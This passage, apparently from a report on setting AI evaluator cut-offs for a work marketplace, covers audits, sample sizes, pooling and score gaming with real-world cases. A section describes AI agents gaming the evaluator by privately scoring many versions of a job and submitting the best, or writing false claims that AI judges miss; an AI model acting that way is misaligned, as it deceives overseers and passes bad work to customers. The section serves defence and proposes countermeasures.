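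Late outcomes also make the cut-off respond to old problems. If 20 faults from last month are discovered together, the cut-off rises by about 0.1 and automatic approval stops, even if engineers repaired the evaluator two weeks ago. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) identifies the general issue as whether late information is still useful when it arrives.

Outcomes that never arrive do more damage. Each of the system's three decisions reveals something different:

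- after an automatic approval, the marketplace hears about a fault only if a customer notices and complains;
- after an automatic rejection, it learns that the job was good only if the worker appeals and wins;
- after a human review, it has the reviewer's verdict.

The easiest outcomes to collect are the reviewers' verdicts, which come from jobs that the evaluator could not confidently approve or reject. Suppose workers find a kind of bad job that scores 0.99 and so is approved without review. If customers don't notice the problem either, the algorithm counts each of these jobs as a success and lowers the cut-off.

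Some statistical guarantees can hold even when outcomes are late or missing. The guarantee in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) holds with late outcomes if the delay doesn't depend on whether the decision was right. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) allows bad outcomes to be reported sooner than good ones, as happens with complaints, but still requires a condition on which outcomes are never reported. A marketplace that relies on complaints would fail any such condition, because whether it ever hears about a job depends on whether the job was bad.

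### Random audits of automatic decisions

The remedy is to check some automatic decisions at random. After the evaluator approves or rejects jobs, software picks, say, one in 20 and sends it to a person before the decision takes effect. The reviewer should not see the score or know that the job is an audit. Because the choice doesn't depend on the score, complaints or suspicions, the audited jobs are a fair sample of all those decided automatically.

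With 600 automatic approvals and 150 automatic rejections a week, this means about 38 audits on top of 250 ordinary reviews. The 30 audited approvals would normally include one or two bad jobs. In the earlier example, where scores ran nine points too high, 13% of approvals were wrong, so the audits would find about four bad jobs. An alarm set to go off at four or more would do so in about 3% of normal weeks and 56% of weeks with the fault. The marketplace would then have about a 91% chance of noticing the fault within three weeks, whereas without audits it might never notice.

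Audits can reveal changes that a stored set of old jobs cannot. For example, if nobody used to submit night photographs, the old jobs contain none. Audits also shorten the wait for outcomes, because a reviewer tests the payment code now instead of waiting for a customer to complain. However, they measure the reviewer's opinion, so they miss faults that reviewers can't see.

Audits also cost money. Each one costs 4, and if 1% of approved payment checks are faulty, it prevents 2 of harm on average, so the marketplace pays a net 2 for the information. Facial recognition is harder to audit because nobody knows who a random passer-by is. The nearest equivalent is to send actors whose faces are on the watchlist through the crowd, as in both tests of Corsight's software.

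A cut-off can be adjusted automatically using audit results. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies algorithms that receive an outcome only when they request it. Wang and Simeone consider an operator who can follow only a limited number of cases at once, such as a clinic with too few staff to track all its patients. Their system picks cases at random and gives more weight to outcomes that were less likely to be observed. They show that when delays are unpredictable, the plan with the best worst-case limit is to choose a fixed share of cases at random and follow each for as long as its outcome could take to arrive. In their experiments, which included tumour images and question answering, error rates came close to the target.

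The weighting can make the cut-off jump. If the marketplace audits one approval in 20, each false approval it finds counts as 20. With a step of 0.005, one false approval raises the cut-off by about 0.1, from 0.98 to 1.08, and stops automatic approval for the next 1,600 jobs. Dividing the step by 20 prevents these jumps but raises the limit on excess errors from five to about 100, and that limit holds only on average because the result depends on which jobs the software happens to pick for audit.

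For a category as small as payment checks, letting people act on the audits is probably better. The duty manager could suspend automatic approval after four bad jobs in one week. The committee would then have a fair sample of outcomes to help it decide whether to recalibrate the scores, go back to the previous evaluator or move the cut-off.

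## How much data a separate cut-off needs

If the marketplace gives a category its own cut-off, it has to check that cut-off using outcomes from that category alone. Image tagging produces plenty of outcomes, but payment checks may produce so few that nobody can tell whether a cut-off is good or just did well by chance.

### What 30 error-free approvals prove

Suppose staff check 30 payment jobs that the evaluator approved automatically, and find nothing wrong. The true share of bad approvals could still be nearly 10%. If that share is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent jobs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 9.5%, staff would still find no errors in 30 jobs 5% of the time.

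Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives the general formula while proposing tests for software that reads invoices and bank statements. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than *η*, a tester who finds no errors needs

*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − *η*)

| Highest acceptable error rate | Error-free cases, one category | Twenty categories | Twenty categories, all limits holding together |
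|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 580 | 1,140 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,180 | 2,340 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 | 11,940 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 | 119,780 |

The numbers in the last column are larger because each test can go wrong. If each of 20 independent limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 64% chance that at least one is. Lonkar therefore divides the 5% among the tests. With 20 categories, each test gets 0.25%, which doubles the number of cases needed.

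Even these numbers are optimistic. An evaluator that wrongly approves 0.5% of jobs, half the permitted 1%, has a 22% chance of getting through 299 jobs without an error. Allowing up to three errors in 773 jobs would give the marketplace the same assurance, but this evaluator would still fail more than half the time. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier's template are not independent, and neither are 300 payment checks by three workers who each keep making the same mistake.

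Collecting the cases may also take too long. If the evaluator approves 60 payment checks a week and the marketplace audits one in 20, collecting 299 outcomes will take almost two years. By then, the model behind the evaluator will probably have changed.

### Why the best cut-off on a sample disappoints

Those limits apply to a cut-off chosen before anyone looked at the test cases. A manager who uses the same jobs to choose a cut-off and to judge it will overestimate how well it works. Suppose a sample contains nine bad payment checks, and the highest-scoring one got 0.91. A cut-off just above 0.91 would have approved none of them, a false approval rate of 0%. But the next bad job is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has a one in ten chance of scoring higher than all nine, and the false approval rate among new bad jobs will average 10%.

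Medical researchers have measured this effect because they often choose a test's cut-off from the same patients they use to report its accuracy. They usually pick the cut-off with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity (the share of ill people the test detects) plus specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) minus 1. In *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data driven selection of optimal cut-off values*, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) simulated studies of 20 to 1,000 patients. When true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, studies of 40 patients put them at around 90%, and studies of 200 put them at 86%. Smoothing the data or assuming that scores follow a particular distribution reduced the bias, but these methods did worse when their assumptions were wrong.

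Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, found the same problem in real data. They combined 100 studies of a depression questionnaire and treated their 44,503 participants as a whole population. The best cut-off in that population was 8, with a sensitivity of 80.4%. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes and found the best cut-off in each sample.

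| People in each sample | Range of "best" cut-offs | Samples with a best cut-off of 7 to 9 | Average overstatement of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | 45% | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 79% | 1.8 points |

Sensitivity was affected most because only one participant in ten had major depression, so a sample of 100 contained about ten cases. Specificity, which depended on the other 90, stayed within about a point of its true value. The marketplace has the same problem with bad jobs. If 2% of payment checks are faulty, a sample of 500 checks contains only about ten faulty ones, and the cut-off depends on how those ten happened to score.

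Researchers had been mistaking this kind of noise for real differences. Levis and colleagues cite a review in which 76% of 172 studies of depression questionnaires found a best cut-off that differed from the standard one. In 40% of those, the researchers recommended their own cut-off for the group they had studied. Yet large combined analyses found no substantial differences in accuracy between groups. A marketplace that tuned a cut-off for each of twenty small categories would probably also get twenty different cut-offs, even if the evaluator worked equally well in all of them.

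When Levis and colleagues used a cut-off of 8 in every sample instead of searching for the best one, average sensitivity was within one percentage point of the true value at every sample size. This supports using cut-offs based on costs, such as 0.98 for payment checks, which the marketplace set without searching a sample. The marketplace still needs outcomes to check that the scores are calibrated, but no search will have biased its estimate of the error rate downwards.

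### A large sample of the wrong cases

More data does not help if it comes from unrepresentative cases. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three AI systems on 46,299 breast-screening examinations from Sweden. They set each cut-off so that the system would detect cancers at the same rate as two radiologists reading every scan. Then they reset it using deliberately unrepresentative samples and measured the difference. The ranges below cover the three systems.

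| Sample used to set the cut-off | Where they applied it | Change in cancers detected | Change in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans from Philips machines | GE machines | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |
| Scans from GE machines | Philips machines | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |
| Women aged 40–49 | All ages | +19% to +36% | +130% to +232% |
| Recent cancers, older healthy scans | All years | +17% to +19% | +87% to +130% |

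With a cut-off set on Philips images, two of the three systems missed about 30% of the cancers they should have found on GE machines. When the cut-off was wrong in the other direction, the systems detected more cancers but also raised many more false alarms. In the last row, the sample mixed old and new scans unevenly, so the cancers and the healthy scans came from different machines and software versions.

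The smaller changes in the study are harder to interpret. Leaving out women with the densest breasts, only about 3% of those screened, seemed to raise detection by 6–7% and false positives by 27–35%. But the detailed results show that the cut-offs from most of the skewed samples were set to find about 58% of cancers, compared with 54% for the representative sample. That difference alone could raise detection by about 7%, though it is far too small to explain a change of a third between manufacturers.

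Formulas for sample size assume that the sample resembles future cases, so they cannot reveal this problem. If 299 error-free payment checks all came from small shops, the marketplace can infer little from them about large retailers. Even a large and varied sample may not be enough. Google's developers had results from 115,973 mammograms at five NHS services, but according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), a trial run at 12 sites still showed that the cut-off needed resetting.

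The Swedish results are also a reason to split categories. Combining GE and Philips scans would have produced a larger sample, but the resulting cut-off might have suited neither machine. The marketplace therefore has to weigh the unreliable estimates from small categories against the risk that large ones hide real differences.

### Pooling, shrinking and grouping

The simplest compromise is to pool categories that resemble each other. Checks on refunds and on subscription payments, for example, might share a cut-off because they involve similar code and costs. But good results in the larger category can then hide bad ones in the smaller, as can happen when tags and payment checks share a single error target.

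Another compromise is shrinkage, which moves a small category's estimate part of the way towards the common one. The fewer outcomes a category has, the further its estimate moves. It is better for the marketplace to shrink the estimated error rate and then apply the cost rule than to shrink the cut-offs themselves. Shrinking the cut-offs would move the one for payments from 0.98 towards the 0.80 used for tags, even though the marketplace already knows that payment errors do more harm.

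Suppose staff check 40 payment jobs with scores near 0.97 and find no faults, while in all categories together 3% of jobs with that score are bad. The marketplace decides to give the common rate as much weight as 100 payment jobs. The new estimate is

(0 + 100 × 0.03) / (40 + 100) = 2.1%

At the original costs, a payment check should go to a person if it has more than a 2% chance of being bad. Based on the 40 jobs alone, the marketplace would approve jobs like these, but based on the shrunken estimate, it would review them. The weight of 100 is a judgement at first. Once the marketplace has data from many categories, it can estimate the weight from how much their true error rates differ. The more they differ, the less weight the common rate should get.

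A more formal approach lets the data decide which categories belong together. Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, group classes whose scores have similar distributions and set one cut-off for each group. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that set cut-offs by ranking past scores. Adapted to the marketplace, the procedure would be:

1. Divide the verified jobs at random into two parts.
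2. Use one part to group categories whose bad jobs get similar scores. Put categories with too few bad jobs to compare into a common group.
3. From the other part, take the *n* bad jobs in each group and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
4. Choose *α*, the largest acceptable chance of approving a bad job, and calculate *k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up.
5. Set the group's approval cut-off just above the *k*th score. If *k* is larger than *n*, send every job in the group to a person.

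A new bad job from the same mix of work is guaranteed to have at most a chance *α* of approval, by the ranking argument above. The new job is equally likely to take any of *n* + 1 places, and the evaluator approves it only if it lands in one of the top *n* + 1 − *k*.

Suppose four payment categories have 15 bad jobs each and *α* is 5%. On its own, each category gives a *k* of 16, so none can have automatic approval. Together they have 60 bad jobs and a *k* of 58, so the cut-off goes just above the 58th score. A new bad job then has at most a 3 in 61 chance of approval.

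The 5% limit applies to the group as a whole, so a single category may exceed it. If the share of a category's bad jobs above any given score is never more than three percentage points higher than the group's, that category's limit is 8%. The 5% is also an average over all the samples the marketplace might have drawn. With samples of 60, about one in 20 would produce a cut-off that lets through more than 10% of bad jobs. The limit applies to the share of bad jobs that the evaluator approves, not the share of approvals that are bad.

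### Choosing on one sample and testing on another

Lonkar's rule for financial documents deals with the optimism problem by using separate data to choose and test the cut-off. The operator uses validation data to look for a cut-off that minimises the combined cost of errors and reviews. The cut-off must also keep each serious type of error, such as a wrong amount or a missing minus sign, below a limit set in advance, and send people no more cases than they can handle. The operator then tests the chosen cut-off on data that nobody has used before, and must not relax it after seeing the test errors. If no cut-off meets every limit, the system does not qualify to work without human review.

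For each serious type of error, the test compares the limit with the upper end of the plausible range for the error rate, not with the observed rate. A system with no wrong amounts in 30 documents would therefore fail a 1% limit. A system that fails one limit fails the test, even if its average is good. Lonkar proves that any weighted average can rank one system above another that does better on what matters most.

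The paper contains no experiment, and Lonkar acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework on real documents. The framework leaves the choice of limits to each operator, and a strict limit will keep some good systems out. For example, the evaluator with a 0.5% error rate would usually fail, and the marketplace could not retest it on the same 299 jobs because they would no longer be untouched data.

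Refusing to automate partly makes up for its drawbacks by letting the marketplace collect data faster. While staff review every payment check, the evaluator can record which ones it would have approved, a practice engineers call shadow mode. Lonkar recommends starting this way. At 60 would-be approvals a week, the marketplace would have 299 outcomes in five weeks instead of almost two years.

### When to split off a category

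The marketplace should give a category its own cut-off only if it expects to save more than it loses by estimating that cut-off badly. When scores are evenly spread, the cost of a wrong approval cut-off grows with the square of the distance from the right one, which gives a simple formula:

expected weekly saving = ½ × *d* × *K* × (*g*² − 2*s*²)

*d* is the number of jobs a week per unit of score near the cut-off, and *K* is the cost of a false approval. The gap *g* is the distance between the shared cut-off and the category's own estimated one, and *s* is the standard error of that estimate, or how far it typically falls from the truth. One *s*² is the loss from using an imperfect cut-off, and the other corrects for chance, which makes gaps look larger than they are. The formula assumes the shared cut-off is known precisely, which is reasonable if it is based on far more data than the category's.

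Engineers can estimate *s* by drawing many random samples from the category's verified jobs, allowing repeats, and seeing how much the estimated cut-off varies between samples. They should also allow for wrong guesses about costs, which moved the payment cut-off by 0.02 in an earlier example. Resampling can't show whether the verified jobs are representative, so somebody has to check that separately.

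Here are three candidates, each compared with the cut-off it would otherwise share.

| Candidate | *d* | *K* | *g* | *s* | Expected weekly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment checks, good estimate | 1,000 | 200 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 280 |
| Payment checks, poor estimate | 1,000 | 200 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −140 |
| Tags for night photographs | 2,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

A category should get its own cut-off only if the saving exceeds the cost of testing and auditing it. Payment checks probably justify one if their estimate is good. Otherwise they should share a cut-off with similar categories until more outcomes arrive, and the marketplace can send more of them to people in the meantime if it is worried about payment errors. Night photographs should keep the ordinary tagging cut-off, because a separate one would save only 0.5 a week, which is less than the cost of one review.

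## Whether people and AI agents exploit known cut-offs

The marketplace pays for any job whose score reaches the approval cut-off, so some workers will try to raise the score without improving the work. This can defeat both fixed and adjustable cut-offs.

### Four kinds of gaming

| Kind | Example | Possible with one shared cut-off? |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the case | A worker makes a job look more thorough than it is | Yes |
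| Resubmitting | A worker keeps sending in a bad job until it passes | Yes |
| Splitting | A worker divides a large job into small ones that get less scrutiny | Only if scrutiny depends on size |
| Relabelling | A worker presents a payment check as image tagging | No |

Customers could get around the cut-offs at Elkan's bank by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. The bank requires a 96% chance that a $1,000 payment is legitimate, but only 85% for a $100 payment. If the chance is 90%, it refuses one payment of $1,000 but accepts ten of $100. The bank can prevent this by applying the cut-off to a customer's total payments over a period.

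Relabelling is a drawback of separate cut-offs in particular. In the earlier example, separate cut-offs saved the marketplace 1,080 a week compared with the best shared cut-off. A bad payment check that passes as a tagging job costs 200, while a review would have cost 4. Six of these a week would cancel the saving, and the example had about 20 bad payment checks a week. The marketplace can prevent most relabelling by having the customer choose the category before any worker sees the job. But if payment checks carry a higher fee, some customers will mislabel them too.

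### Poverty scores in Colombia

In the 1990s, Colombia began scoring families from 0 (poorest) to 100, using interviews about their housing, education, income and household. Urban families with 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Municipal officials ran the interviews and processed the answers. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, looked for cheating by comparing the number of people on each side of 47. Without cheating, the numbers should change smoothly from one score to the next.

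Their 2010 draft covers about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. Until 1997, there was no clear drop in the number of people at a score of 47. Some time after July 1997, the national government gave municipal officials the formula that turned answers into scores. In 1998, the number of people fell sharply just above 47, and by 2001 that drop had almost doubled.

The 1999 recession made more people poor, but it can't explain a break in the scores at exactly 47. National household surveys from 1997 and 2003, in which nobody stood to gain by lying, show no such break when scored with the same formula.

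The answers also looked suspicious. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31. Across the country, about 415,000 people had answers nearly identical to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with half of the people in a 1993 survey. Camacho and Conover estimated that roughly three million people had altered scores, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified.

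This is strong evidence that somebody falsified scores to get people under the line, but weaker evidence that releasing the formula caused this, because the study has no comparison group of municipalities without the formula. At about the same time, the public was also learning that an interview alone did not bring benefits, which gave mayors seeking votes more reason to change scores. In the six months before an election, the drop was larger where the previous mayoral race had been close.

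The cut-off of 47 was in use before the cheating became visible. Officials who wanted to get a family under it also needed to know which answers would lower the family's score. Publishing the marketplace's cut-off of 0.98 would therefore reveal much less than publishing how the evaluator works.

The pattern in Colombia suggests that officials manipulated scores, but applicants can do this too. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) attribute a similar cluster of welfare scores in the country of Georgia to households. Colombia introduced a new questionnaire and a secret formula in 2003, but Camacho and Conover cite later research that found individuals manipulating that version too.

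### American mortgages and the score of 620

A known cut-off can also affect how carefully people examine the cases near it. American lenders use the FICO score, which ranks borrowers by their credit history. In the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, advised against lending to people with scores below 620.

*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) compared loans to borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620, using data on more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006 that lenders had sold to investors. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, so their loans should default at almost the same rate. Among loans that required little proof of income, there were more than twice as many just above 620 as just below, and those just above were 10–25%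 more likely to default within two years. The average default rate was 5%, so this is about 0.5 to 1 extra default per 100 loans.

They attribute this to investors' reliance on the score, which made loans above 620 easier to sell. A lender who expected to sell a loan had less reason to check what the score leaves out, such as whether the borrower's income was secure. They found no significant difference in defaults at a similar cut-off of 600 for loans with full proof of income, where less depended on the lender's own enquiries. They also doubt that borrowers manipulated their scores, because raising a score usually takes three to six months.

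Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, dispute that loan sales explain the jump in defaults at a credit score of 620. In their data, which include loans that lenders kept, defaults jump at 620 but the share of loans sold does not. They argue that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had required lenders to adopt 620 as a rule for their own checks, so lenders looked harder at anyone below it, whether or not they planned to sell the loan. The jump in defaults persisted among loans from 2008–2009, after the private market for mortgage securities had collapsed.

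Bubb and Kaufman also find it implausible that a small rise in loan sales caused a large rise in defaults. In data from one lender, the original team had estimated that the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 percentage points at 620, from over 90%, while defaults rose by 10 points, from about 12%. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, nevertheless maintained that, for riskier loans with little proof of income, both the share sold and the time it took to sell them affected lenders' checks.

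Both sides accept that lenders checked borrowers less carefully just above 620. The study therefore can't show that anyone falsified a score, but it suggests that people do less work on a case once they know its score is good enough. A worker who expects a payment check to reach 0.98 may likewise skip the last few tests.

The marketplace could look for both problems near its own cut-off. Of 100 jobs that score within 0.005 of the cut-off, about 50 should score above it. By chance, 59 or more would do so only about 4% of the time. Staff could also check whether the jobs just above the cut-off are worse than those just below. Scores from language models often cluster at round numbers, so the marketplace should compare the results with those from before it announced the cut-off.

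### Raising the cut-off to allow for gaming

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models gaming as a two-move game. The decider publishes a rule, and then each applicant changes their application only if approval is worth more to them than the money or effort it takes. The change doesn't make them any more deserving. For example, children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, but if a school selects pupils on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads.

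Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example in which applicants have true scores from 1 to 100 and deserve approval if they have at least 50. Approval gives applicants a benefit of 1, and each point they add to their score subtracts a third from their net benefit, so adding three points is never worthwhile.

| True score | With a cut-off of 50 | With a cut-off of 52 |
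|---|---|---|
| 48 | Buys two points and passes | Fails |
| 49 | Buys one point and passes | Fails |
| 50 | Passes | Buys two points and passes |
| 51 | Passes | Buys one point and passes |

A cut-off of 52 makes every decision correct, but applicants who score 50 or 51 must pay to raise their scores before getting an approval they already deserved. In the marketplace, workers who refused to pad their jobs would wait longer for their pay while staff reviewed them.

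The right increase depends on what a point costs, which may vary between people. Suppose members of a second group must pay two-thirds per point, so they will buy only one. With a cut-off of 52, an applicant from this group with a true score of 50 fails, while one from the first group with the same true score passes. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) proves that when one group's costs are a fixed multiple of another's, raising the cut-off never narrows the gap between the groups in what deserving applicants must pay, and may widen it.

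### Why secrecy can backfire

The marketplace could try to prevent gaming by keeping its cut-off secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this is reliable, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) show in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* that secrecy can also lead to more errors.

The cut-off of 52 in the example worked perfectly only because everyone knew what it was. Suppose the decider doesn't announce it, and applicants guess from their friends' results that it is 51. Those with 50 buy one point, those with 51 buy none, and both fail although they deserve to pass. If they guess 53 instead, those with 50 give up because three points cost too much, and those with 52 buy a point they don't need.

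Ghalme and colleagues call the increase in the error rate the price of opacity. Let *E* be the share of applicants whose result changes because they have to guess. They prove that all these applicants would pass under the public rule and fail under the secret one. If a share *c* of all applicants are in this group and deserve to fail, secrecy corrects *c* errors and creates *E* − *c* new ones:

price of opacity = (*E* − *c*) − *c* = *E* − 2*c*

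The corrected errors are all errors the public rule makes, so *c* can't exceed that rule's error rate. Secrecy therefore makes decisions worse whenever *E* is more than twice that rate.

They then simulated gaming with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. The simulated applicants saw some past decisions, inferred the rule and changed their applications. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about nine percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions, and by about four even when they had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few decisions, roughly half of the creditworthy ones failed under the secret rule but would have passed under the public one. One applicant would have got a loan with her original application, but she changed it because most of the people she knew had been refused, and the lender turned her down.

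Secrecy did reduce errors in some of the researchers' other tests. The loan results also depend on how the researchers simulated applicants' behaviour, and they judged creditworthiness by the site's risk scores instead of actual repayments. In the marketplace, a worker who guesses the cut-off slightly wrong would usually get a human review, which is less harmful than a refusal.

A decider can also reveal part of the rule, for example by announcing several possible cut-offs that include the real one. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that choosing the best set to announce is NP-hard if applicants' prior beliefs can take any form, so no known fast method always works. Publishing the cut-off and keeping the evaluator's workings private is more practical.

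### Random cut-offs and random checks

The decider could instead make the outcome near the cut-off partly random. In Braverman and Garg's example, it could approve a third of applicants with a score of 49, two-thirds of those with 50 and everyone with 51 or more. Each extra point then adds at most a third to the chance of approval, which is worth no more than the point costs, so nobody gains by buying one. With one applicant at each score, this rule makes two-thirds of an error on average. The fixed cut-off of 52 makes no errors, but deserving applicants spend a total of 1 on points. If an error also counts as 1, the random rule does less harm overall.

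However, once nobody is buying points, the decider has a reason to abandon the random rule, because it can get every decision right by approving exactly those applicants with 50 or more. Applicants who expect this will start buying points again. Braverman and Garg prove that the decider has this incentive whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed one. As in the flood-plain problem, the decider needs some way to commit itself to the rule.

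A random rule also treats identical jobs differently and makes resubmission more attractive. An applicant with a score of 49 who could try three times, with a new draw each time, would have a 70% chance of passing at least once.

Random audits of approved jobs treat workers more equally, because an audited job still passes if it is good. But auditing one job in 20 is a weak deterrent if a worker who is caught loses only the pay for that job. If all of a worker's bad jobs get past the evaluator, the penalty for each one caught, on top of the lost pay, would have to exceed the pay for 19 jobs to make cheating unprofitable.

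### Resubmitting until a job passes

A bad job that has a 5% chance of passing seems a small risk. But if the worker can submit it 20 times and the results are independent, the chance that it passes at least once is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Honest workers also benefit from a second attempt, because the evaluator sometimes fails good work. Suppose 900 good jobs each have a 90% chance of passing per attempt, and 100 bad jobs each have a 5% chance.

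| Attempts allowed | Good jobs approved | Bad jobs approved | Share of bad jobs among those approved on the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 810 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 891 | 10 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 899 | 14 | 36% |
| 20 | 900 | 64 | Almost 100% |

The second attempt gets 81 more good jobs approved, along with about five bad ones. The third adds only eight good jobs and almost as many bad ones as the second. At the costs used earlier, a tagging job is worth approving automatically if its chance of being bad is at most 20%, and a payment check if its chance is at most 2%. If these pass rates held for both categories, taggers should get two attempts, but a payment check that fails once should go to a person.

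The marketplace could also carry earlier results over to the next attempt. Before the first attempt, the odds that a job is good are 9 to 1. Bad jobs are 9.5 times as likely to fail as good ones, so each failure divides the odds by 9.5. Good jobs are 18 times as likely to pass, so a pass multiplies them by 18. After one failure and one pass, the odds are

9 ÷ 9.5 × 18 = 17 to 1

which is a 5.5% chance that the job is bad, as in the table. After two failures and a pass, the odds are only 1.8 to 1. The corrected score is then 0.64, so the job goes to a person without any need for a separate limit on attempts.

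These figures assume that a worker learns nothing from a failure. If each failure raised a cheat's chance of passing on the next attempt by one percentage point, a bad job would pass within 20 attempts 96% of the time. But resubmitting an identical job doesn't help if the evaluator always gives the same job the same score. Honest workers also learn from failures, and an old score shouldn't count forever against someone who has fixed a real fault. A reviewer can judge whether the fault has been fixed.

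The marketplace also has to count attempts by job instead of by account. If a new account costs almost nothing, people can get around a limit of two attempts per account by opening more accounts.

### When AI agents make gaming cheap

The Colombian and American studies concern people and institutions. The main reason to expect more gaming from AI agents is that they can revise a job quickly and easily. Braverman and Garg's example shows what happens as points become easier to gain.

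| Cost of one point | Lowest cut-off that keeps out everyone below 50 | Cost of passing with a true score of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 52 | 0.67 |
| 1/10 | 59 | 0.90 |
| 1/30 | 79 | 0.97 |
| 1/60 | None | – |

If each extra point costs a sixtieth of the value of approval, an applicant with a true score of 49 can profitably raise it to 100, so no cut-off works. In a marketplace that serves both people and agents, problems begin even when points cost more. If agents pay a thirtieth per point and people pay a third, a cut-off of 79 keeps out agents that do bad work, but it also rejects every human worker with a true score from 50 to 76, all of whom deserve approval.

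Limits on attempts may not restrain agents either. An agent with private access to a similar evaluator could score 20 versions of a job and submit only the best. The marketplace would record one attempt, with no earlier ones to carry over. The marketplace could use a second evaluator, built on a different model, to check approved jobs. If the second evaluator also passes 5% of bad jobs and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, a bad job's 64% chance of passing falls to about 3%. The second check adds little if both evaluators make the same mistakes.

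A better defence is to score things that are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues give the example of spam with a link to harmful software. Removing the link would help the message get past a filter but defeat the spammer's purpose. An evaluator that only reads a worker's report on some checkout code is easy to mislead, because false claims are no harder to write than true ones and AI judges often miss them in prose. If the evaluator instead runs the worker's tests on versions of the code with known faults, the worker has to write tests that find those faults.

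### Whether moving the cut-off helps

A fixed public cut-off gives workers time to learn what passes, as officials may have done in Colombia. But changing the cut-off from 47 would have achieved little once officials could choose the answers. A municipality that could give 45,000 people a score of 31 could have met a stricter cut-off just as easily. Colombia changed the questionnaire and the formula, which at least made the old combinations of answers useless.

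If a cut-off is adjustable, people can also exploit the way it is adjusted. Workers can lobby for a lower cut-off or ask the marketplace to move their kind of job into a more lenient category. They could also lower a self-adjusting cut-off by submitting a long run of easy jobs done well. Requiring recorded evidence for each change makes lobbying harder, but it doesn't help much if the evidence consists of scores that workers have already inflated.

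Suppose workers have found a way to make bad payment checks score 0.99. Raising the cut-off from 0.98 to 0.985 stops none of these checks, but honest jobs that score between those cut-offs must wait for review. Raising it above 0.99 stops the bad checks only until workers find a way to score higher. The marketplace should instead suspend automatic approval for payment checks, have staff review them, and repair the evaluator before using its scores again.

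## How cut-offs set the amount of human review, and what reviewers do with it

Suspending automatic approval sends every payment check to a person. That protects customers only if the marketplace has enough reviewers and they notice the faults. The same is true on ordinary days, when the cut-offs determine how many jobs reach the reviewers.

### The same cut-offs, three times the work

Suppose the marketplace handles 10,000 jobs a day and its staff can review 800. If 5% of the scores fall in the review band, staff get 500 jobs and finish them all. If harder jobs raise that share to 15% while the cut-offs stay the same, staff get 1,500 jobs a day and the backlog grows by 700 a day. After five such days, 3,500 jobs are waiting. When the share returns to 5%, staff can review 300 extra jobs a day, so they need another 12 working days to catch up.

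The escalation rate therefore depends on where the scores lie as well as on the width of the band. Muric and Minton simulated three sets of scores, each with one cluster near 0 and another near 1. The first set splits the cases equally between the clusters, the second puts 70% in the upper cluster, and the third puts 70% in the lower. Cut-offs of 0.20 and 0.90 would send 33% of cases to human review in the first set, 40% in the second and 25% in the third. The rates differ because about half of the upper cluster scores below 0.90, while only 14% of the lower cluster scores above 0.20.

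You also can't tell from a system's accuracy how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracies differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### A preset cut-off of 0.90 in a steel inspection system

A cut-off that sounds reasonable can send nearly every case to human review. In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) describe software that sorts photographs of steel surfaces into six kinds of defect. It decides without human review only if its confidence is at least 0.90 and at least 0.10 above its confidence in the next most likely defect. They chose these values while building the prototype and kept them for the final test on 270 images.

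| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Correct | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 50.6% | 12 | A person |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 79.9% | 223 | A person |
| 0.90 or more | 33 | 93.1% | 33 | The software |

People had to review 237 images (87.78%) to catch two errors. The model was underconfident, with an average confidence of about 80% even though it was right 99% of the time. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya suspect poor calibration and recommend correcting it before anyone uses the system in a factory.

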